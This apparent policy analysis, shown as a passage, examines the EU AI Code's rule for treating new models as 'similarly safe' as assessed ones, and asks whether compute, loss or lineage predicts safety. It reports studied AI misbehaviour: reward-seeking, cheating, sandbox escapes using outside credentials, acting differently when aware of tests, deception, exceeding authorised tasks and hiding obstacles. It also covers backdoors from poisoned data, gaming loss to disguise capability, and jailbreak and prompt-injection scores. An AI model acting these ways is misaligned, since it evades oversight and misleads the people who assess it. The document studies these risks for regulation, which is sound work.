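| Hacking tasks completed | 55% | 58% | 31% |
| Jailbreak attempts resisted | 95% | 95% | 82% |

The medium model can count as similarly safe for biological risks. For cyberattacks, the developer has to argue that the extra three points are a negligible error or don't materially increase the risk. If it can't, independent evaluators must test the model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

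The small model scores lower on both capability tests, but jailbreaks succeed against it more than three times as often. A weak model that helps almost anyone who words a request cleverly could do more harm than a strong one that nearly always refuses. The developer has to estimate the risk to find out whether it would, even though it hoped the comparison would make that estimate easier.

A small model is also cheaper and faster to run, so many more people may use it, or one person may run thousands of copies. The Code lists the number of users and high-volume processing among the possible sources of risk. Ignoring these factors when comparing models would be like copying a level crossing to a line with faster trains without checking that it is safe at the higher speed.

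Campos's account is right about the external work but seems too optimistic about the developer's own work. The four reductions don't remove the internal assessment of Sonnet and Haiku. The Code also has a general principle that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and that nobody needs to duplicate an assessment that is still appropriate, so the developer may be able to shorten the internal assessment, though how much is a matter of judgement.

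### How the rule differs from rail law

The Code covers most of the ground of European rail law's four conditions, but it handles them differently.

| Question | Rail reference system | Safe reference model in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Does it need an operating record? | Yes, it must be proven in use | No |
| Does it meet current standards? | It must still qualify for approval | It must have completed the Code's assessment, unless it was on the market before 10 July 2025 |
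| Must functions and interfaces be similar? | Yes | Not as such, but the new model may bring no materially different risk scenario |
| Must the conditions of use be similar? | Yes | There is no separate condition, but differences in affordances count |
| What if the new system differs? | The proposer shows that it is at least as safe, or adds safety measures | The developer shows that the risk isn't materially higher, or the full duties apply |
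| Who checks the comparison? | An independent assessment body | The developer, which justifies its judgement to the AI Office |
| What does the comparison save? | A separate estimate of the risk | External evaluation, and some reporting and publication |

A railway that uses a reference system can avoid estimating the risk, but an independent body still examines its reasoning. Under the Code, a developer that relies on a comparison must still estimate the risk but does not need independent evaluators, who are the people most likely to notice that the comparison is wrong.

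This is the weakest point of the rule, though a reference model assessed under the Code will normally have had its own external evaluators. An outsider could check only the comparison, by reading the developer's justification and repeating a few of the benchmarks on both models. This safeguard would take less work than a full evaluation.

The lack of a required operating record is easier to understand, since a minimum like the French two years would leave developers with almost no models to compare with. But a model can become a reference on the day of its release, before anyone outside has used it much. The belief that $R_{\text{old}} \le R_{\text{max}}$ then depends entirely on tests and analysis. Models released before July 2025 have a record by now, at least 17 months long if they are still in use, but the Code doesn't require a developer to examine it before using one of them as a reference.

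The Code also compares the two systems slightly more leniently than rail law does. It allows any increase in risk that isn't "material", a word it doesn't define.

#### Could each new model become the next reference?

This tolerance would matter more if developers could build chains of comparisons, as manufacturers of hip implants did. Appendix 2 doesn't explicitly settle whether they can. It requires a reference model assessed under the Code to have completed the full assessment, and it treats the exempted duties as parts of that assessment. The most natural reading is therefore that a model that skipped external evaluation can't become a reference.

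That reading would keep every new model within one step of either a fully assessed model or a model from before July 2025. On a looser reading, each model could be slightly more capable than the last without an external evaluator assessing any of them.

#### What happens when a reference loses its status

If a developer discovers that a reference model was less safe than it thought, it has six months to find another reference for each model that relied on the old one, or to fulfil all the duties it had skipped. US device law has no such deadline.

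OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's model for everyday conversation, in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August. A developer on that schedule could withdraw a model before the six-month deadline without ever having it externally evaluated.

The six months apply only to the duties the developer had skipped. If the problem with the reference model suggests that the other model's risks are also unacceptable, the developer must separately add safety measures or, if necessary, take that other model off the market.

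### The drafters' reasons and the critics' objections

In a statement that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces alongside the Code, the independent experts who led the drafting said they wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. But they warned that the Act's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations could cover hundreds of models within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced. They wanted the Commission to change the threshold or let companies contest it quickly.

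Appendix 2 also eases this problem by letting developers and evaluators concentrate on the most capable models. Campos describes it as one of the clauses that keep the Code focused on frontier models.

The wording of the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) suggests that the idea was narrower at first. The draft used the term "safe originator models", presumably for models from which developers make others, for example by further training. In its response, *EU AI Act* (2025), Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, welcomed the draft's efforts to avoid duplicate work on such derived models.

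The final version doesn't require the two models to be related. A developer could train a new model from scratch, with different data, and still use an older one as the reference. This makes the rule useful for more models, but there is less reason to expect unrelated models to behave alike.

The third draft also helps to explain why Appendix 2 uses words such as "material" and "negligible" instead of numbers. The drafters wanted to avoid proxy measures where possible, and they removed several numerical indicators, such as hours of engineering work, partly because developers might meet the numbers without achieving the purpose behind them. A developer could likewise meet a limit on benchmark scores by choosing benchmarks on which its new model does badly. Without numbers, though, two careful developers can reach different conclusions about the same pair of models, as with the rail criteria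 for a significant change.

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, objected that developers need to publish summaries only when a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and even then only as far as necessary. In its view, this greatly reduces public scrutiny of their safety practices.

Without a summary, people outside the company and the AI Office may not know that the developer relied on a comparison, or which model was the reference. The drafters could fairly reply that, if the comparison is sound, a summary for a small model would mostly repeat what the developer had already published about the large one. A short public notice naming the reference model and the risks covered would address most of CSET's concern and take almost no work.

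### How developers use the rule

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers that want to follow the Code. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the point of view of an imaginary company and warned that it might not fully comply with the Code. The template repeats the conditions of Appendix 2 almost unchanged. For a similarly safe model, it lets the company run lighter evaluations to confirm that the model stays within known bounds, reduce external evaluation and monitoring for the risks concerned, and simplify its reports. The company must still watch for unexpected behaviour and revise its judgement if it learns something new.

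METR's template is stricter than the Code in one respect. When the company chooses a reference model, it considers what monitoring and incident reports have revealed about that model, which supplies some of the operating record that rail law requires. But the template's permission to run lighter evaluations seems to go further than the Code, which exempts similarly safe models from external evaluation but not from the developer's own. A company that copied the template might therefore do less than the Code requires.

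OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how OpenAI follows the Code, refers to Appendix 2 directly. Every six months, OpenAI considers whether to update the Model Reports on its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary for a similarly safe or safer model. The summary omits the requirement that the model be similarly safe for every identified risk. It also exempts models from updates if their capabilities haven't "materially changed", whereas the Code refers to changes in propensities and affordances as well. The fuller framework may be more exact.

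OpenAI is vaguer about external evaluation. It writes that it "may" ask outside experts for input, but does not explain when it would use a comparison instead.

A comparison of models for harmful manipulation would have little evidence to draw on. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and considers monitoring after release a better safeguard than testing before release. METR's template leaves a blank where the company should define a measurable level of the risk. If developers have hardly begun to measure manipulation, equal scores are weak evidence that two models are equally safe in this respect.

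#### The August 2026 update to GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) shows how a developer reasons from an earlier model. It is the system card, or public safety report, for updated versions of two models, Sol and the smaller Luna. OpenAI released the updated versions in ChatGPT on 6 August and kept the July versions in its programming and work tools. The card applies OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, so the comparison didn't have to meet the conditions in Appendix 2.

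OpenAI classed both updated models below "Critical", its highest level for cyberattacks, because their measured capabilities were similar to those of the July versions, which were also below that level. It tested nearly finished versions of the updated models instead of the final ones, and justified this by saying it had added no training designed to improve hacking skills between the two.

The argument therefore contains two comparisons. Test results support the claim that the nearly finished models resemble the July models. The claim that the released models resemble the nearly finished ones depends on what OpenAI intended the last stage of training to do, and training for one purpose can have other effects.

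OpenAI also compared the July and August versions of Sol on two of its three tests for the most serious biological risks.

| Test | Level that would cause concern | Sol, July | Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which proteins bind to a target | 30% | 7.6% | 5.27% |
| Designing DNA that binds to certain proteins | 90% | 13.7% | 12.55% |
| Predicting how well variants of a virus shell package their contents | 0.600 | 0.529 | Not run |

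OpenAI skipped the third test because a model reaches the level of concern only if it exceeds the limit on a majority of the three, and the updated model was below it on two. It referred readers to the earlier card for details of the third test. Skipping the test was sound under OpenAI's own rule, but the July model had come closest to the limit on that test. Appendix 2 requires the new model to score no higher than the assessed model on every relevant benchmark, so staying below the limit on two tests wouldn't be enough if the third was relevant.

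The card also shows a practical difficulty with the Code's condition on scores. Sol solved 97.06% of the problems in one set of hacking challenges, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. If a future model also scored 97%, a developer couldn't rule out that it was better at hacking.

OpenAI also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because it keeps changing the tests and how it grades them. A developer that wants to compare two models therefore has to run the same tests on both instead of relying on old results.

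A developer also cannot assume that the smaller of two models will score lower. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, the smaller model, Luna, scored 82.97%, higher than Sol. OpenAI counted refusals as correct in this result, so Luna may have refused more often rather than known more. Either way, the developer would have to investigate before treating Luna as similarly safe.

### What the AI Office can check

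The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on new general-purpose models since August 2026. For existing models, its powers begin in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. A model from before July 2025 can therefore already serve as a reference, even though the AI Office cannot yet enforce the rules on it.

When a developer leaves out external evaluators, the AI Office becomes the main outside check on the comparison. The Office receives a Model Report containing the developer's justification, the results of all relevant evaluations and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. It can ask for more examples, and for detailed descriptions of the model's design and safety measures, which the developer must keep for at least ten years. To test a claim of similarity, the Office could ask for examples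 from the same evaluation for both models and look for differences that don't show up in the scores.

This work takes skilled people. In their 2025 statement, the experts who led the drafting praised the AI Office's technical staff but thought there were far too few of them. They recommended expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people, and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. Campos expected the AI Office to increase pressure on companies gradually and fine them only as a last resort. If so, it would probably respond to a doubtful comparison by first requesting more evidence, and the model could stay on the market in the meantime.

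## Whether training at a similar scale makes AI models similarly safe

A simpler rule than the Code's would compare two models by how much computation went into training them. If a developer trained one model with $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations and showed that it was acceptably safe, another model with about the same training compute would count as similarly safe. The Code doesn't allow this, because its conditions concern risk scenarios, test scores and known differences. But training compute is much easier to establish than any of those, and several laws already use it as a criterion for which models need attention.

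### The case for comparing models by training compute

The best argument for this rule comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to data that predict how a model's average performance improves with more training compute. A typical one has the form

$$L(F) = L_\infty + a F^{-\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the training compute and $L$ is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. $L_\infty$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If $\alpha$ were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove about 11% of the reducible loss. The curve is regular enough for a developer to forecast a large model's loss from a few small models before training it.

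Models with more compute also tend to do better on practical tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model with capability $C_m$ gets the following score on a benchmark of difficulty $D_b$:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(s_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $s_b$ describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Within a family of models that share the same data and methods, capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so two members with similar compute should be about equally capable.

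A developer can also work out how much compute it will use before training starts. For example, 10,000 chips, each doing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, will do about $10^{25}$ operations in 30 days. An inspector could check the figure against electricity bills or invoices for rented chips. Capability tests have to wait until there is a model to test, and their results depend partly on the testers' skill.

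These advantages help to explain why lawmakers set thresholds by compute. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at $10^{25}$ operations. Two state AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use $10^{26}$ operations to define the frontier models they cover, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

These laws use compute thresholds to select models for scrutiny, so it only has to be true that models trained with more compute are more dangerous on average. Excusing a model from scrutiny because it used the same compute as an assessed model would be justified only if models with the same compute were alike in nearly everything that can cause harm. Similarly, heavy lorries cause worse crashes than light ones, but a lorry still needs its own brake test even if another of the same weight has passed.

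### Company rules based on effective compute

AI companies once used scale in a somewhat similar way. Their early safety policies used effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by how efficiently the developer uses it. If a developer doubles its compute and its new methods get three times as much out of each operation, effective compute rises sixfold. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase, and OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework called for them after every twofold increase. Between these steps, a developer could largely rely on its earlier results, so the earlier model served as a kind of reference system.

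Anthropic adopted version 3 of its policy in February 2026. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes the changes. Anthropic now relies less on pass-or-fail capability thresholds and more on an overall judgement of risk. It publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models, and if a new model is "significantly more capable", it has to discuss how the new model affects the previous report.

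The older assessment is still the starting point, but a change in capability, rather than compute, now calls it into question. That seems an improvement, although somebody has to decide what "significantly" means. Mythos Preview, the first model Anthropic assessed under the new version, had already reached the top of many of the tests that could have helped with that decision.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 still argues partly from older models, claiming for example that experience with them makes severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment (propensities that conflict with what the developer intended) unlikely in the current ones. It lists as one limitation that capabilities and propensities could change suddenly with scale. The report therefore treats scale as a reason to doubt the comparison, while a rule of likeness would rely on it.

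### The same compute achieves more each year

Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations. Ho and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of compute with the formula

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

The constant $k$ is how strongly capability depends on compute, and $b$ stands for the quality of the methods and data. Ho and colleagues estimated $k$ at 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. They then found that $b$ had risen by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore shrinks each year by a factor of

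$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

At this rate, a training run of $10^{25}$ operations produces a model as capable as one that would have taken $6 \times 10^{25}$ a year earlier, or $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ two years earlier. A model trained at the EU's threshold today would therefore be as capable as one trained two years ago with well over California's threshold.

The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because the three LLaMA families give different values of $k$. The table below shows what each value would imply for a run of $10^{25}$ operations.

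| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent run one year earlier | Equivalent run two years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 | 4 times | $4 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ |
| LLaMA | 5 times | $5 \times 10^{25}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Average of the three | 6 times | $6 \times 10^{25}$ | $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 20 times | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $4 \times 10^{27}$ |

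Each family contains only four models, and Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result. Given the statistical uncertainty, the yearly gain could be anywhere from a factor of 1 (no gain) to 50. They also had too little data to check whether the gain is the same for small and large training runs. But even a fourfold yearly gain is a problem for a rule that treats models as alike when their training compute is similar. A new model would differ from a two-year-old reference with equal training compute as much as if it had been trained with sixteen times the compute.

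A regulator could try to correct for this by comparing effective compute, but it would then need to know how efficient each developer's methods were, which Ho and colleagues could only estimate within a factor of fifty. This would remove most of the simplicity that made compute attractive as a measure.

Some models also benefit from compute that doesn't appear in their own total. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model acquires some of the large one's abilities with a fraction of the compute, so Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of this analysis. Training data written by other models cause the same problem. A rule that compares compute in the final training run might match a distilled model with a much weaker one that learned from ordinary text.

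#### Frontier models below the American threshold

In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took considerably less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to progress in algorithms, which has contributed more than compute to the recent growth in capability. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in one run, and since June Anthropic has wanted American laws to lower their threshold to $10^{25}$.

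*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure of $10^{26}$ includes the later stages of training. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov notes that the word "most" leaves open whether the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more. Anthropic's statement doesn't give the compute used for any individual model, so nobody outside the company can say which models are similar in scale.

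### Later training and its effect on capability

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of the model's skill at solving scientific problems, writing programs and acting as an assistant comes from this second stage.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes a different measure of scale for comparing developers' models: their pretraining loss. This avoids much of the trouble with compute, because better methods and data also lower the loss. Developers can also measure it before they start reinforcement learning, and so before the model is finished.

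Kaplan replied with the figures in the following table. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses Ho and colleagues' method but a different scale.

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
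| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, mostly because of reinforcement learning. A regulator who compared models by loss would have accepted o3 as similar to GPT-4o and asked questions about GPT-4.5, which is less capable than o3.

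The size of the gap is easier to grasp in units of compute. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o3 has 2.51 at its highest reasoning setting. By their formula, a developer who kept the same methods would need to multiply its training compute by

$$e^{(2.51 - 1.77)/0.168} \approx 80$$

to achieve the same improvement. The values of $k$ for the separate LLaMA families give anything from 40 to nearly 500. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, and a full count would include it. OpenAI hasn't published the amounts, so it's unclear how much of this gap a comparison of total training compute would have revealed.

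The relation between loss and capability score isn't stable even within the Fable series. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the score rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by more than five times as much and the score rose by 4.8 points. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) reports that loss at OpenAI has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. The rise in capability scores hasn't sped up nearly as much.

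Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. To show that $R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{old}}$, a developer needs an upper bound to rule out that the new model is more capable than it looks. A loss equal to the reference model's doesn't provide one.

#### Comparing loss between companies

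The losses in the table can't be compared across developers, because each company measures them on its own text and in its own units. For example, companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) explains in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,200 units. If one company splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,900, the models' losses per token are 0.92 and 0.63.

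Agreeing on a common text and a common unit would fix that. It's harder to stop a developer from making its model's loss worse than it needs to be. According to 凤凰网's account of Kaplan's argument, a developer could, for example, raise the loss by changing how it finishes pretraining, without hurting the final product. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would cost the developer almost nothing, and it would be an easy way to make a new model pass as no stronger than an old one.

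#### Tools and computation at the time of use

Many current models can work on a problem for a short or a long time before answering, so a model's capability can vary even though its training compute is fixed once training ends. For this reason, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots results across levels of reasoning effort instead of giving one score per model. If a developer tested the reference model at low effort and customers run the new model at high effort, equal training compute is weak evidence that the two are similar.

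Tools have a similar effect. When Anthropic asked 18 of its staff about Mythos Preview, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four thought it would have an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its tasks. That work would not change the model's parameters.

Safety also depends on safeguards. According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. An assessment of Fable would not be enough to justify offering Mythos to the public, even though the two have the same training scale.

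### Propensity in closely related models

Capability tends to rise with scale, but there is no comparable law for propensity, or how a model tends to behave. The best evidence on propensity comes from models that share most of their training and still behave differently.

#### Two stages of one training run

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied what they call reward-seeking, a model's propensity to do what it believes the grader will reward, even if its developer or user wants something else. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because the grader usually rewards what the developer or user wants. For example, an honest model and a reward-seeking model will both tell the truth if the grader rewards truth.

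Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it thinks the grader wants. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The more the copies' behaviour differs, the more it depends on the model's beliefs about the grader.

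They applied this to two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved early and late in one reinforcement learning run that contained no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. On 14 other programming tests, where the documents concerned harmless coding style, the model also sided with the grader more as training went on. Its tendency to side with users over developers, or the reverse, changed comparatively little, so the training seems to have affected its attitude to graders in particular.

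Both versions came from the same pretrained model, so a comparison by pretraining would treat them as identical. The late version had more training in total, but OpenAI hasn't said how much more. Neither version had the safety training that the released o3 received, so the percentages don't describe the product customers used.

Højmark and colleagues also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose parameters anyone can download, and a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on its tests. The two models have the same size and pretraining, but the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

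Kaplan's post offers an explanation for such differences. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in how one task awards points can teach the model to pursue a high score for its own sake. Whether Anthropic fixes that mistake affects the model's propensities but barely changes its training compute.

#### Small changes in the training data

The content of a small amount of data can matter more than its quantity. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) tested small models on "poisoned" data, examples planted to produce bad behaviour. Some poisoned data had little effect alone, but when the researchers added clean examples that contrasted with it, the model could acquire a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger.

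Adding clean data doesn't dilute the effect of the poisoned data, probably because the contrast between the two teaches the model when to misbehave and when not to. A developer would not discover the problem by comparing the sizes of the two training runs, which are almost equal, or by inspecting only the added data, which is clean. It is not yet clear how far this result applies to frontier models.

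#### Claude Mythos 5 and 5.2

A model can also be safer than a related one. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely than its predecessors to leave its sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to stop a program from touching anything outside. In a sandbox that Anthropic had weakened on purpose, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026).

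Anthropic hasn't published the training compute of either model. Mythos 5.2 is clearly the more capable model, so whatever made it more dangerous in one respect didn't increase this risk. Applying an assessment of Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 would have overstated this risk about twelvefold.

Part of the improvement may come from Mythos 5.2 recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of the model's internal workings during simulated conversations. Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that influence a real choice in 43% of the conversations, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark. The rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to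 53% for Fable 5.1.

That experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls the result tentative. If it holds up, the two models differ more in when they behave well than in how they behave, and evaluators can't distinguish these differences from a test score. In peralice's other tests, Fable 5.2 lied and overstated its results about as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

#### Larger and smaller models of one generation

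In the previous section's example, a developer assesses a large model fully and then treats the medium and small ones as similarly safe. Kaplan's post contains some evidence that smaller models are not necessarily less risky, from four models that Anthropic put through the later stages of training at the same time. Their scores come from an automated audit of misaligned behaviour, in which lower is better.

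| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The smallest model scored worst. Kaplan thinks stronger pretrained models learn the intended lesson from alignment training more easily. The differences are modest, and Kaplan considers the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested. The small model might still be the least dangerous overall, since it can do less, but a developer can't assume its propensities are as good as the large model's.

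#### A model that OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and then shelved it. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

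The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that it scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. GPT-6.1, the version between them, wasn't good enough to release, so a model's place in a series of versions guarantees little about its safety. If OpenAI had skipped the tests and relied on GPT-6.1's resemblance to GPT-6 Astra, it would probably have released GPT-6.1. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of any of the three models, so the case doesn't show that they were similar in scale.

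### Models that did score alike

The results of a new model can sometimes be predicted from those of its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, had similar results, though OpenAI found exceptions. The newer model took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file, that had blocked its work.

OpenAI's July 2026 system card has more detailed evidence for an earlier pair, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write the last reply instead, and counted how often the new replies broke its content rules. Overall, it expected GPT-5.6 Sol to break the rules about as often as GPT-5.5. Only two categories changed by a statistically significant amount. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses on mental health fell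 from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient test of significance and didn't correct for the number of categories, so these two changes might be due to chance.

The same card reports that when GPT-5.6 worked on programming tasks by itself, it went beyond what the user wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, for instance by taking actions nobody had asked for, although the absolute rates were low. Those conversations would hardly have revealed this difference. The comparison therefore holds for one hazard but not another, as with the two pumps in an earlier section.

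OpenAI also lists scores for resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. A score of 1 is best.

| Model | Attacks through connected services | Attacks through search and other functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
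| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

The jump from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 in the middle column is very large for a change of one version number. But the three GPT-5.6 models score nearly alike, even though Sol is the flagship and Luna the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI presumably trained the three with quite different amounts of compute, so their shared generation of safety training seems to explain their similar scores better than scale does.

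Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Opus 5.5 left the weakened sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, a model from a larger class. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests for chemical and biological risks and did at least as well on every hacking test reported. Comparing capabilities would have worked well for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. But when Opus 5.5 acted as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

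A risk assessment can also change without any change in a model's scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the estimated risk of catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low" because Anthropic had become less certain after models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. A developer that had relied on a new model's similarity in scale to an older one would have had to notice that the older model's assessment was now in doubt.

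### What a difference in scale is good for

A large increase in training compute is a good reason to test again, and a developer knows about it before training starts. If a developer doubles its compute and uses the same methods and data, the formula of Ho and colleagues predicts a rise in capability of $0.168 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.12$. The frontier has been rising by about 0.55 a year on the same measure, so doubling compute is equivalent to two or three months of ordinary progress, and ten times the compute to about eight months. The absence of an increase is a weak reason not to test, because new methods, later training and better tools can each have a comparable effect.

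Equal scale is most informative when almost everything else is equal too. If a developer repeats a training run with the same data, reinforcement learning tasks and safeguards, and changes only the random starting values, it is reasonable to expect similar capabilities. Light testing might be enough to confirm this. But the developer's confidence would come from the matching data, tasks and safeguards, and the equal compute would add very little.

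Knowing how a developer trained a model would help a regulator more than knowing how much compute the training used. Useful facts include when the developer trained the model, whether training started from an older model's parameters or used another model's outputs, which reinforcement learning tasks the developer added or repaired, and what tools and reasoning time users will get. Each of these gives a tester something to check.

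Developers publish little about the scale of their training. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes the training data in general terms and gives no figure for compute. Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the training section of the Mythos 5.2 card and those of earlier cards, yet METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. People outside Anthropic have no figures for comparing the scale of the two models' training.

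## How a comparison between two AI models can be tested

A developer who wants to rely on the assessment of an older model has to compare how the old and new models behave, because training figures can't establish that they behave alike. The developer can run the same tests on both and check that the new model does no worse. It can also search for differences that nobody thought to test for.

### What a comparative argument has to show

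*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 publications to find what claims, arguments and evidence people use in safety cases. A comparison starts with what the paper calls a marginal safety claim, for example that a model is at least as safe as the version it replaces on stated measures. Such a claim does not establish how safe either model is.

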